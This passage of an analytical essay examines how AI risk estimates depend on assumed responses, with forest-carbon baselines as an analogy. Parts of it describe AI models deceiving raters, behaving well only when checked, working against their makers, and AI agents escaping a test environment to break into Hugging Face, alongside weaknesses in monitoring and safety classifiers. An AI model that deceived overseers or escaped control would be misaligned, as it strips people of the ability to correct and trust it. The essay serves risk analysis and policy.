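Fire could also make a forest baseline too low. *Helping tropical forest protection keep up with a fast-changing world* (2026), a post by one of the synthesis's co-authors, reports that fire caused 42% of the world's loss of tree cover in 2025, more than double its share twenty years earlier. A developer who set a baseline in 2012 from the previous decade's clearing would not have anticipated that. If farmers cleared less forest than expected while fires destroyed more, the baseline could be too high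 or too low.

### Taking the baseline away from the developer

In November 2023 Verra released VM0048, a method under which developers no longer set their own baselines. According to Calyx Global's *VM0048 after two years* (2026), independent data providers instead estimate future deforestation for a whole country or state and assign each project a share. Baselines now last six years instead of ten. In a preliminary analysis of 15 Brazilian projects, the firm found that they would receive about 40% fewer credits on average. A project that had claimed four times as many credits as it should have would need to lose 75% of them. The new method may therefore remove only part of the excess, though the baselines of these 15 projects may have been less inflated than average.

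The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market (ICVCM), which awards a quality label to carbon credits, approved VM0048 and two other methods in 2024. Its *Integrity Council approves three REDD+ methodologies* states that independent baselines substantially reduce the risk of issuing too many credits. Juerg Fuessler, a member of its expert panel, disagreed and stepped down. In *Statement Juerg Fuessler ICVCM REDD decision stepping down expert panel* (2024), he judged that the methods in their current form did not meet the council's own principles.

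The new baselines still rely on past averages, which are too high wherever deforestation is falling. Swinfield and colleagues point out that this would not bias the whole market if regions joined at random. But a government has more reason to join if it expects deforestation to fall anyway. The market could also backfire if landowners clear more forest beforehand because they expect their region to join.

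Swinfield and colleagues propose issuing credits only after comparing each project with similar unprotected forests over the same period. This would account for new policies and new threats, and developers could not profit from a frightening prediction. But someone could deliberately damage the control areas to make a project look better, as West and colleagues acknowledge.

### Incentives and honest mistakes

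A developer earns more by predicting more deforestation because, as West told Eos, a more "catastrophic" baseline lets a project claim more credits. But West and colleagues also offer two innocent explanations for high baselines. Developers may have relied on alarming past trends that no longer applied, and the rules discouraged them from updating a baseline for ten years.

Honest mistakes alone could leave most projects in a credit market with inflated baselines. Suppose 100 developers set baselines in good faith, half too high and half too low. Those with low baselines expect few credits and may decide that their projects won't cover their costs. Most of the projects that go ahead will then have inflated baselines.

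There is evidence that developers' choices added to the problem. Developers could pick from several approved methods, and Swinfield and colleagues cite research showing that developers tended to pick those that gave higher estimates. For most projects, another approved method or different settings would have produced a more credible figure. The co-author's post says the choices all leaned towards too many credits, "sometimes inadvertently". More recently, Calyx Global found that some projects had applied for verification early enough to avoid the new baselines, though it adds that some of them may have been unable to wait. Developers had a financial incentive and the freedom to choose a method, so it is unsurprising that the errors ran in one direction, though none of this proves that any particular developer cheated.

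The tenfold figure should not be applied to warnings in other fields. The CDC did not earn more by projecting more Ebola cases, and CBO does not earn more by projecting a larger deficit. Forecasters without a financial stake can still exaggerate, for instance to get people to act, but they do not consistently overstate the danger. The IEA, for example, has sometimes understated it by projecting too early a peak in fossil fuel use. When the people who choose the method would also have to pay for safeguards, as when a company assesses the risks of its own product, they have a financial incentive to understate the danger.

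## What published AI risk estimates assume about the response

Nobody sets rules for AI risk estimates as Congress does for CBO's budget projections. Some authors state what response they assume or give a separate figure for each response, while others publish one number without stating the response they assume. The estimates also cover different outcomes. Some are for an AI takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them, and others are for an existential catastrophe, which would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

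### Leaving the response out, or counting it

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, stated her baseline in the title of a 2022 essay, *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. Cotra uses "transformative AI" to mean AI powerful enough to cause an explosion in scientific and technological progress. She considers the most straightforward way to build it, which would take "very little innovation in techniques". In this scenario, a developer trains one large model on many kinds of task, from writing software to playing games, and reinforces whatever human judges rate highly.

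Cotra also assumes that companies race to build the most powerful models they can and use only simple safety measures, such as correcting bad behaviour when they notice it. This kind of training rewards any behaviour that gets high ratings, including deceiving the raters when that works. A sufficiently capable model could eventually get the best ratings by taking control from the people who give them.

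Cotra's baseline resembles the European label "with existing measures". Developers still do ordinary safety work but take no measures aimed at this particular problem. Her conclusion is conditional on this baseline, so it is not a forecast of takeover.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six, and the chance of one caused by AI that does not share human values at about one in ten. These figures allow for people taking the dangers more seriously as the risks grow. Ord thought that estimates based on "business as usual", with concern and resources staying at their present level, would have been substantially higher and misleading. Ord compared the situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which people will probably remove before anyone pulls the trigger.

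Ord compares business as usual to Russian roulette with two bullets in a six-chamber revolver, so he expects the response to halve the total risk, from one in three to one in six. The comparison covers all existential risks together and gives no business-as-usual figure for AI alone. If the response halved AI risk too, that figure would be about one in five. Ord's one in ten for AI already includes the expected response, so anyone who discounts it because "society will respond" counts the response twice.

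Survey questions often leave the baseline to the person answering. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked AI researchers how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5%. The question calls for a forecast, so a careful respondent would allow for society's response to the risk, but readers cannot tell from the answers how large a response each researcher assumed.

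### Barnett's argument about society's response

In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (November 2023), the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that many stories of AI catastrophe rest on an unstated assumption that society will miss the danger until it is too late or do little about it. The argument is much like Schubert's about sleepwalk bias, applied to AI. Barnett saw clear signs that the assumption was false, including the executive order on AI safety that President Joe Biden had signed two days earlier. Because Barnett thought regulation was likely anyway, he wanted people who worried about AI to concentrate on making that regulation well designed.

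The criticism applies to authors who describe a world in which nobody responds seriously to AI risk and then present it as the world to expect. It does not apply to Ord, who counted society's response in his estimate, or to Cotra, who stated that her scenario lacked specific countermeasures.

One commenter, JWS, strongly agreed with the direction of Barnett's argument and tried to explain the oversight. JWS described the Bay Area community behind many AI risk arguments as libertarian and inclined to think that governments don't know what they are doing, and mentioned its slogan "Politics is the Mind-Killer". That could explain why people left the response out, but it isn't evidence about how well governments will respond, since someone who distrusts governments for bad reasons can still be right about them.

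Barnett's main example was Biden's order, which Donald Trump revoked on his first day back in office in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. A forecaster who treated the order as permanent would have been too optimistic about that part of the response. But the revocation does not refute Barnett's broader claim, because companies, other governments and the public can respond too.

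A more serious difficulty is that paying attention to a danger does not necessarily reduce it. Barnett's evidence better supports the inflation argument's first premise, that people respond to a danger they can see coming, than its second, that their response reduces the harm. The danger from AI may also be unusually hard to see coming. Cotra argues that training can teach a model to behave well whenever people are checking, so the warning signs could stay weak until the model is hard to stop. Barnett could reply that earlier, less capable models would deceive people clumsily and get caught. The disagreement would then be about whether those failures would be alarming enough, and early enough, to produce a response that works on later models.

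Matthew Barnett summarized the views that set him apart from others in the field in an April 2024 post in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, and wrote that these views made him more optimistic about AI and "less likely to support heavy regulations". Someone can expect a strong response and also want a weaker one. If many people reason this way, their optimism makes a strong response less likely, so forecasters also have to allow for that effect.

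### Estimates that vary the response

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research said on the group's podcast that his "P(doom)", or probability of an AI catastrophe, would depend on how one defined the question. His post *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) makes the response part of the definition by giving the risk of AI takeover under each of five plans, which are suited to different levels of political will.

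Plan A requires enough political will for a strong international agreement that slows development for years. Under Plan B, the US government helps its companies gain time to work on safety. Under Plan C, the leading company uses much of its lead over competitors to work on safety without such help. Under Plan D, only a small team works on safety, inside a company that gives it little support and limited computing power. Under Plan E, hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort on safety. Greenblatt estimates the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E.

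The estimated risk of takeover is 7% with the best response and 75% with nearly no effort, which is almost 11 times as high. People who accept both figures could therefore still publish very different forecasts if they disagree about politics. The outcome for humanity is not close to certain in either case.

The two figures also limit how far a near-no-action estimate can exceed the forecast. Suppose Plan E has a one-in-five chance of being the plan that the world ends up with, and every other plan leaves a risk of at least 7%. The forecast is then at least

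$$0.2 \times 75\% + 0.8 \times 7\% = 20.6\%$$

so the 75% figure would be at most 3.6 times too high as a forecast. The true ratio would be smaller, because Plans B, C and D presumably carry more risk than Plan A.

Greenblatt's figures are most useful to a planner if they give the risk that would result from imposing each level of effort. In worlds where people actually choose to make almost no effort, AI may look less dangerous and the risk may be lower than 75%.

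Some people also estimate how likely each response is, which is a separate task. Rodriguez and Cox describe a proposal, also called Plan A, for a US–China agreement under which each country regulates its own companies and everyone can verify what the others are doing. The proposal's designers estimate how likely it is to happen. They also estimate that verification hardware would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of a new data centre. A low cost makes the agreement more plausible, though rivals can fail to agree even on cheap measures.

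*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, has two endings that assume different responses to the same warning. In autumn 2027 the public learns of evidence that the leading American company's most capable model is working against its makers, and a small oversight committee decides whether to carry on. In the "race" ending the committee carries on, and AI takes over and kills humanity by 2030. In the "slowdown" ending the company restricts the model, brings in outside experts and builds safer successors. AI does not take over, but a few people end up with enormous power.

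The two endings of *AI 2027* are conditional projections that share the same technology up to the point where they split. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours introduced the scenario as a forecast of how the world might reach "AGI by 2027 and AI takeover by 2030". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. This introduction covers only the race ending, so a listener would not learn that the scenario also describes a response that works. Because so much depends on one committee vote, the split also resembles the threshold example, in which no single announced risk can be correct.

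### Pandemics and AI safeguards

The most systematic recent estimates concern a narrower danger, epidemics caused by people. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the yearly risk of such an epidemic, accidental or deliberate, killing at least 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%. That rose to 1.5% if large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, gained several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

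A constant risk of 0.3% a year adds up to about 3% over ten years, and a risk of 1.5% a year adds up to about 14%. The higher figure assumes that models have certain capabilities, but it doesn't assume that nobody responds. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, participants gave separate forecasts for scenarios with particular safeguards, so the 1.5% presumably includes each expert's own guess about how well companies and governments would protect against misuse. The risk "without safeguards" would be a different estimate, and probably a higher one.

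When the same people answer questions about several scenarios, their general optimism or pessimism affects all of their answers. The difference between two of their answers is therefore better evidence about what the safeguards or capabilities do than either answer alone or a comparison of separate surveys.

A research group called Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether access to LLMs helped people with laboratory work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 after seeing the results. They also predicted that an outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold improvement from LLMs. Laboratory skill is only one obstacle to causing an epidemic, so a large gain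 in skill need not raise the risk in proportion. These forecasts do not show how governments will react to such a result, which would need a separate forecast.

### Paul Christiano's estimates

In November 2026 Paul Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. He heads the Alignment Research Center, helped to invent the main method of training AI from human ratings, and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September. He opened the lectures by warning of a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", then gave separate estimates for different responses. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) and *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (Wilkins, 2026) report the estimates from the lectures. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview from a week later, contains others.

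| Response assumed | Event | Period | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development as fast as possible | AI takeover | 3 years | "something like a coin flip" |
| "Realistic policy responses" | AI takeover | 3 years | "exceptionally high" |
| Full speed, without precautions that would slow developers much | AI takeover | 1 year | "significantly more than a 10% risk" |
| Not specified | AI takeover | 1 year | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
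| Not specified | AI ends normal life for the listener, through death, enslavement or collateral damage | 1 year | "maybe 20 percent" |
| No slowing of development | Superintelligence exists | 1 year | "maybe a 1/3 chance" |

Christiano says what response some of his figures assume, and more clearly than most people who warn about AI. His coin-flip figure is close to a no-action estimate. His 10% figure seems to be an all-things-considered forecast, because he immediately contrasts it with the higher risk if developers take no precautions that would significantly slow them down. His 20% figure covers a wider range of events than takeover, so it does not contradict the 10%.

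These figures roughly limit how much leaving out the response could inflate the one-year risk. If a takeover within a year would require superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at almost everything, the risk without any slowing cannot exceed Christiano's one-in-three chance that superintelligence arrives. That is about 3.3 times the 10% forecast. The actual ratio is probably lower, since superintelligence would not always lead to a takeover within the same year. On Christiano's numbers, most of the alarm would remain even for a reader who considers only the forecast.

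For the three-year case, Christiano gives a number for the risk without a response, but describes the risk with a response only as "exceptionally high". Wells reports Christiano's hope that the risk is below a coin flip because governments will "slam on the brakes", which implies that braking would reduce it. Readers cannot tell whether "exceptionally high" means 40% or 15%, either of which would be exceptional for a danger of this kind. A number for the realistic response would have been more useful than the one for the fastest path because it would be closer to a forecast.

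Christiano also doubts that a slowdown would work if companies attempted one now. In the interview with Patel, he said that weak security at the leading laboratories could let someone steal the models, or the methods for building them, while the companies paused for safety. An adversary could then race ahead. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports Christiano's view that fixing the security would take at least months, and possibly six to twelve. He wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until the security is fixed.

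A single "slowdown" row in a table of responses would therefore mix two cases. A pause could greatly reduce the risk if security is good, but it might mostly change who builds superintelligence first if security is poor. Christiano thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to it, but he admits that few share his view.

Christiano had used another baseline in a statement on joining the board. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, quotes his claim that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not "currently on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level". The claim describes where present efforts lead, much as UNEP's current-policies figure does for warming. It leaves open whether Christiano expects those efforts to improve, though his joining the board suggests some hope that they can.

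### How the press reported the estimates

Several reports separated the estimates from their conditions. Wilkins's article opens by saying that a coin toss "may be the best odds we get" of averting a takeover "over the next year or so". Christiano gave those odds for the fastest path, the most dangerous one he discussed, and Wells reports them as covering three years. The opening presents the odds for the case with the least response as the best available and shortens the period, although Wilkins quotes the condition two paragraphs later.

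Wells's subtitle attributes the claim that AI "will probably kill most of us" to "a top AI researcher". Christiano had told the audience that for most of them, an AI accident was the most likely cause of death. The most likely cause can still have a probability below 50%. If a person has a 30% chance of dying because of AI, 25% from heart disease, 25% from cancer and 20% from everything else, AI is the most likely cause, but something else will probably kill them. The coin flip does not support the subtitle either, because it concerned takeover on the fastest path, and Christiano thought it only "reasonably likely" that many people would die in a takeover.

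Constantin's headline about a 10% risk next year is sound, because that figure appears to include the response. The title of Patel's interview, *We could be 12 months away from AIs that can overthrow the government*, omits the condition "absent any slowing down", which is given in brackets in the summary directly below. A reader who sees only the title on social media will miss it.

These examples support the inflation argument's fourth premise more strongly than the Ebola headlines do, because the speaker had stated the conditions himself. They suggest that when a speaker gives several conditional figures, the most dramatic one is repeated most widely, but they do not show what readers concluded.

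### Evan Hubinger's estimate

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate in September 2026 that the risk of human extinction from AI within a decade was above 10%. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports it alongside Hubinger's judgement that current models pose little risk. It is unclear from the phrase "above 10% within a decade" what response Hubinger assumed. A personal estimate like this is most naturally read as an all-things-considered forecast, like Ord's, which would already allow for whatever Hubinger thinks companies and governments will do. If Hubinger meant the risk on the present path, readers who expect a stronger response would need to adjust the estimate downwards.

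Hubinger's figure is hard to compare with Christiano's because Hubinger's is a minimum risk of extinction over a decade, while Christiano's is the risk in one year of a takeover, which people could survive. If the risk were constant, 10% over a decade would be a little over 1% a year, and Christiano's 10% for one year is almost ten times that. But the yearly risk may rise steeply as AI improves, so a low risk today can be consistent with a high risk over ten years.

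### Risk before and after safeguards

The risk that AI companies report in published assessments of their own models also depends on the response they assume. Risk before safeguards is what could go wrong if the company released or used a model without measures such as filters on dangerous requests, monitoring and limits on what the model can access. Residual risk is what remains with those measures in place. The first resembles a no-action projection and the second a projection "with existing measures".

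"Before safeguards" is about as ambiguous as "no action". It could mean without filters and monitoring, or also without the training that makes a model less inclined to do harm. A test of a model with its filters off still reflects that training. An assessor has to say which protections the test removed, just as an epidemic modeller has to say whether the public still responds under "no action".

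Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misaligned models, which pursue goals their developer did not intend, into claims that partly separate these steps. The first claim is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong capabilities that they could use covertly. Others concern how likely the models are to be severely misaligned without Anthropic knowing. Two more concern whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic calls prevention "likely" for misalignment that it knows about or that appears only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" for misalignment that it has missed and that affects a model's behaviour everywhere.

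A blog post on the document, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low" since the previous edition. It also describes an eleven-month gap, which Anthropic had not noticed earlier, in a classifier meant to catch dangerous requests. When Anthropic disclosed the gap, it also gave one category of chemical and biological risk a worse rating. For those eleven months, the residual risk had depended partly on a safeguard that was not fully working. A baseline "with existing measures" can fail in the same way when it includes a law that nobody enforces.

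Like CBO's projections, these ratings have a cut-off date. Anthropic's assessment covers models from February to July 2026. A "low" rating means those models, with the safeguards Anthropic had at the time, were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The rating does not cover later models, so it does not conflict with Hubinger's estimate for the coming decade.

### Low risk because of limited capabilities

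Anthropic gave METR, an outside evaluator, the internal version of its Risk Report to review. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

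The review was fairly light and drew only on the document. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it redacted nothing and METR says its conclusions did not change. A reviewer with those restrictions could more easily find gaps in an argument than establish the true level of risk, so METR's criticism of the methods deserves more weight than its agreement that the risk was low.

The reason for a low rating matters because some reasons last longer than others. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only if it is capable enough, tries to, and gets past the safeguards. The residual risk is the product of the three chances:

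$$\text{residual risk} = P(\text{capable}) \times P(\text{tries} \mid \text{capable}) \times P(\text{safeguards fail} \mid \text{tries})$$

Two imaginary models, Aspen and Birch, have the same residual risk for different reasons.

| | Aspen | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is capable enough | 2% | 60% |
| Chance that it tries, if capable | 20% | 20% |
| Chance that the safeguards fail, if it tries | 50% | 1.7% |
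| Residual risk | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Residual risk of a successor that is certainly capable enough | 10% | 0.3% |

An assessor would give both models the same rating today. If the next version of each is certainly capable enough and nothing else changes, the risk from Aspen's successor is 50 times Aspen's, while the risk from Birch's successor is less than twice Birch's. METR's review suggests that Anthropic's models were more like Aspen. Even the figure for Birch's successor is optimistic, because a more capable model may also be better at getting past safeguards.

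Limited capability is also not a response to the danger, since models would have been limited even if nobody had done anything about misalignment. Companies are spending heavily to remove that limit. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributes most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. METR says that much of the evidence has several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders can check little of the reasoning. But the evidence of improvement is clear enough that a forecaster should not assume capabilities will stay where they were in July.

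Capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5, one of the models Anthropic's document covers, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve, and METR could not use the tasks to put an upper limit on its abilities. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success. By August, according to the blog post, Anthropic's own best tests of research ability had saturated, meaning the models scored too high for the tests to measure the full extent of their abilities.

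An assessor who rates risk as low because models have limited capabilities needs to notice when those limits no longer hold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI-driven research. One limitation Anthropic lists for its assessment is that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale". A sudden change would leave little time to strengthen safeguards that had not mattered much before.

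Anthropic's safety policy once committed the company to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance that the risk was acceptable. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes criticism by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that the policy's third version abandoned this commitment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic may still slow down or stop if a model looks too dangerous, but a forecaster who once counted that response as existing policy now has to estimate how likely it is.

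## Which baseline an AI risk warning should state

One version of a document committed Anthropic to slowing down on its own, but after the next version, people could only guess whether it would. Anyone who publishes a warning about AI therefore needs to say which responses it counts, and as of what date. Each of the main baselines suits some readers, depending mostly on what they have to decide.

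### The case for each baseline

A no-action figure helps readers judge how much safety measures would achieve, and an author can give one without guessing what any government will do. If the figure is used only for comparison, it hardly matters that, as critics object, nobody expects a world without safeguards. Defining such a world is a harder problem. Training a chatbot to refuse some requests makes it both safer and easier to sell, so companies would do some of this even if they never thought about catastrophes. An author should therefore name the measures left out instead of writing "if nothing is done".

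A baseline of enacted measures can be checked, because even authors who disagree about politics can look up the laws enacted by a given date. But it goes out of date quickly, and company policies change fastest. Anthropic put three versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it calls a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, into effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. Dating the baseline lets readers see how old it is.

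Much of what currently protects people from AI is voluntary. The UK's AI Security Institute tests the most advanced models before release, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the institute has no legal power to make companies share those models. A baseline that counts only laws would leave out this testing even though it happens, while one that continues present arrangements would assume that companies keep cooperating. The simplest answer is to list voluntary measures separately, so that readers can remove any they don't trust.

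Counting announced measures captures what governments intend to do, but someone has to judge which plans are credible. This is harder for AI than for climate because many AI plans are still statements of principle, whereas an analyst can convert an emissions pledge into tonnes and then into degrees of warming. An author can publish the probability and effect assigned to each plan, which at least lets readers substitute their own numbers.

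An expected-response baseline suits people deciding where to put money or a career. Suppose a donor is comparing two dangers. The first has a 30% chance of causing a disaster if nobody responds, but others are likely to cut that to 3%. The second has a 12% chance, which others are likely to cut only to 10%. If the donor's money removes a tenth of whatever risk remains, it removes 0.3 percentage points from the first danger and 1 point from the second, so a donor who relied on the no-action figures would choose the wrong one.

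The expected-response figure can also hide the reason for acting. The first danger is at 3% only because other people keep working on it. If every donor reads "3%" and stops funding that work, the risk rises back towards 30%. Writing "3%, down from 30% because of work that donors have to keep funding" avoids this.

### Matching the baseline to the reader

| Reader | Main figure | Figure to put beside it |
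|---|---|---|
| Legislators | Enacted measures only | The same, with the proposed law added |
| Investors, donors and people choosing careers | Expected response | The chance assigned to each response |
| Emergency planners | Protections already working | The same, with the most important one failing |
| The general public | Expected response | Enacted measures only |

Legislators need two figures, one for the risk if the law passes and one for the risk if it doesn't, because they are choosing between the two. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* argues more generally that conditional figures give decision-makers a sense of how much their own actions could change the risk. Both figures should allow for how companies would respond in each case, including by moving work elsewhere if the law passes.

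An insurer needs the forecast to set a price, because the price should reflect what will probably happen. A hospital's plan for a cyberattack matters only if prevention has failed, so the hospital should consider what happens if its main defence does not work. It should not count on a bill that Parliament has yet to pass.

The public bears the risk and also helps determine the response, through elections and pressure on companies. People can therefore use both a forecast of what to expect and a second figure for what could happen if everyone made less effort to reduce the risk.

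### What was enacted by 5 December 2026

Applied to AI in December 2026, an enacted-only baseline contains more than it would have a year earlier, though most of it concerns disclosure.

| Measure | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act: rules for general-purpose models | Applying since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act: bans added in 2026 | Applying since 2 December 2026 |
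| EU AI Act: rules for high-risk systems | Enacted, starting in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | In effect since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted, starting on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Enacted, starting in 2027 |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 | In effect since 8 July 2026, voluntary |

The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act*, last updated in October, gives the EU dates, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives the dates for California and Illinois.

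A list of measures in force on 5 December would leave out New York's law, which has been enacted but takes effect 27 days later. A warning about 2028 should include that law in its baseline.

Those dates can change. In May 2026 the EU adopted an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards. A baseline drawn up earlier that spring that counted only enacted law would have started these rules too early.

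The same amendment also tightened the law. According to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, it extended restrictions on harmful uses, such as intimate deepfakes made without consent, while delaying some duties and simplifying others for smaller organisations. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act regulates too much and that the changes were "more cosmetic than real". An analyst could reasonably say that the amendment loosened the law for one danger and tightened it for another. The rules on general-purpose models matter most for a catastrophe caused by the most capable models, and the deepfake bans have very little bearing on it.

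The three US state laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). New York's law covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Developers of these models must report serious incidents within 72 hours, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also register with the state and publish a safety framework. Governor Kathy Hochul announced the first full-time hire at the state's AI oversight office only in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The state's attorney general created an enforcement unit in November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

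Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, or about 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the large-developer category. The law will probably work mainly by helping officials learn about problems sooner, and how much this reduces the risk depends on how they respond. An author who includes the law in a baseline shouldn't assume it will have a large effect.

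The developer's own framework is hard to place in a baseline, because New York's law can make a company publish one but the company largely decides what it contains. An enacted-only baseline can assume that frameworks will exist in 2028, but assuming that they will still contain today's promises requires a forecast.

### What announced measures would add or remove

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it would rest on four guardrails:

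- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third aims could become duties that an inspector can check. The first is closer to a description of success, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute told the Prime Minister that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work for more powerful systems. An author who counted the Compact as though governments had met all four aims would be assuming that the problem had been solved. It seems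 more reasonable to count only the reporting and the independent checks, with a discount for countries that may not join.

New York lawmakers introduced a more definite proposal, the RAISE Act 2.0, at the end of October. It would require state-licensed examiners to assess developers' safety practices. It would also let state officials limit the computing power developers use for training and automated research, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). Companies would report every quarter on how much of their AI research is automated. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic has promised a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027.

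Other proposals would weaken existing law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would give the federal government power to block unsafe models but would also override state laws.

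An analyst cannot add all these plans together, because some would cancel others. Suppose RAISE Act 2.0 has a 40% chance of passing, and Congress has a 30% chance of overriding state laws. If the two events are independent, the chance that New York gets its new powers and keeps them is 28%. They probably aren't independent, since a strict state law gives companies more reason to lobby for a federal override.

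What counts as "announced" also matters. Governor Hochul has said that New York could require an AI "kill switch". CBO would ignore a remark like that until officials proposed a rule, while the IEA would ask whether it was likely to happen. Either approach works if the author states it. The cut-off date also affects what a baseline includes. Britain plans to publish a National Cyber Action Plan on 9 December, so a baseline dated 5 December can count the promise of a plan but none of its contents.

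### What a serious incident might add

Recent events give some idea of how quickly different responders act. In July 2026 a group of AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. RAISE Act 2.0 followed about three months later. Its sponsors cited recent incidents, and a supporter at the campaign group Encode AI specifically mentioned this one. The original RAISE Act passed in 2025 and takes effect in 2027, so even a successful bill may take a year or more to change what companies must do.

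Governments can act faster when they don't need new laws. In late November a cyberattack hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, and the Prime Minister said its speed and nature suggested that AI tools had enabled it. About a week later the Prime Minister's office announced an urgent investigation and a review of every department's defences.

Companies can act immediately. According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. The pause is already in effect, but it is not a law and the company can end it. A pause on general release does not in itself stop a company from training stronger models or using them internally, so it should reduce misuse by customers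 more than it reduces the risk of losing control of a model inside the company.

For a harm in 2027, an expected-response baseline should consist mainly of company decisions and executive orders. New statutes belong in a forecast for 2028 or later. After a serious incident, an author might expect mandatory testing before release, limits on computing power or a forced halt to some training. A government might also drop safeguards to help its own companies move faster, for example if the public blamed a foreign rival's AI for the incident.

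### A model warning

All the probabilities in this example are invented. The harm is adapted from New York's legal definition of catastrophic risk, which is useful because a court may have to interpret it.

> This warning is based on laws, company policies and proposals up to 5 December 2026. It concerns a single incident between 1 January 2028 and 31 December 2029 in which an advanced AI model acts without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's control, and so helps to cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion of property damage. The chance of such an incident is 10%, allowing for what governments and companies will probably do. It is 12% if enacted laws take effect as written, companies keep their present policies and nobody takes further action.

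A table behind the warning shows where the 10% comes from.

| Position on 31 December 2027 | Chance of this position | Chance of harm given it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US and China both enforce a limit on AI training | 15% | 4% | 0.6% |
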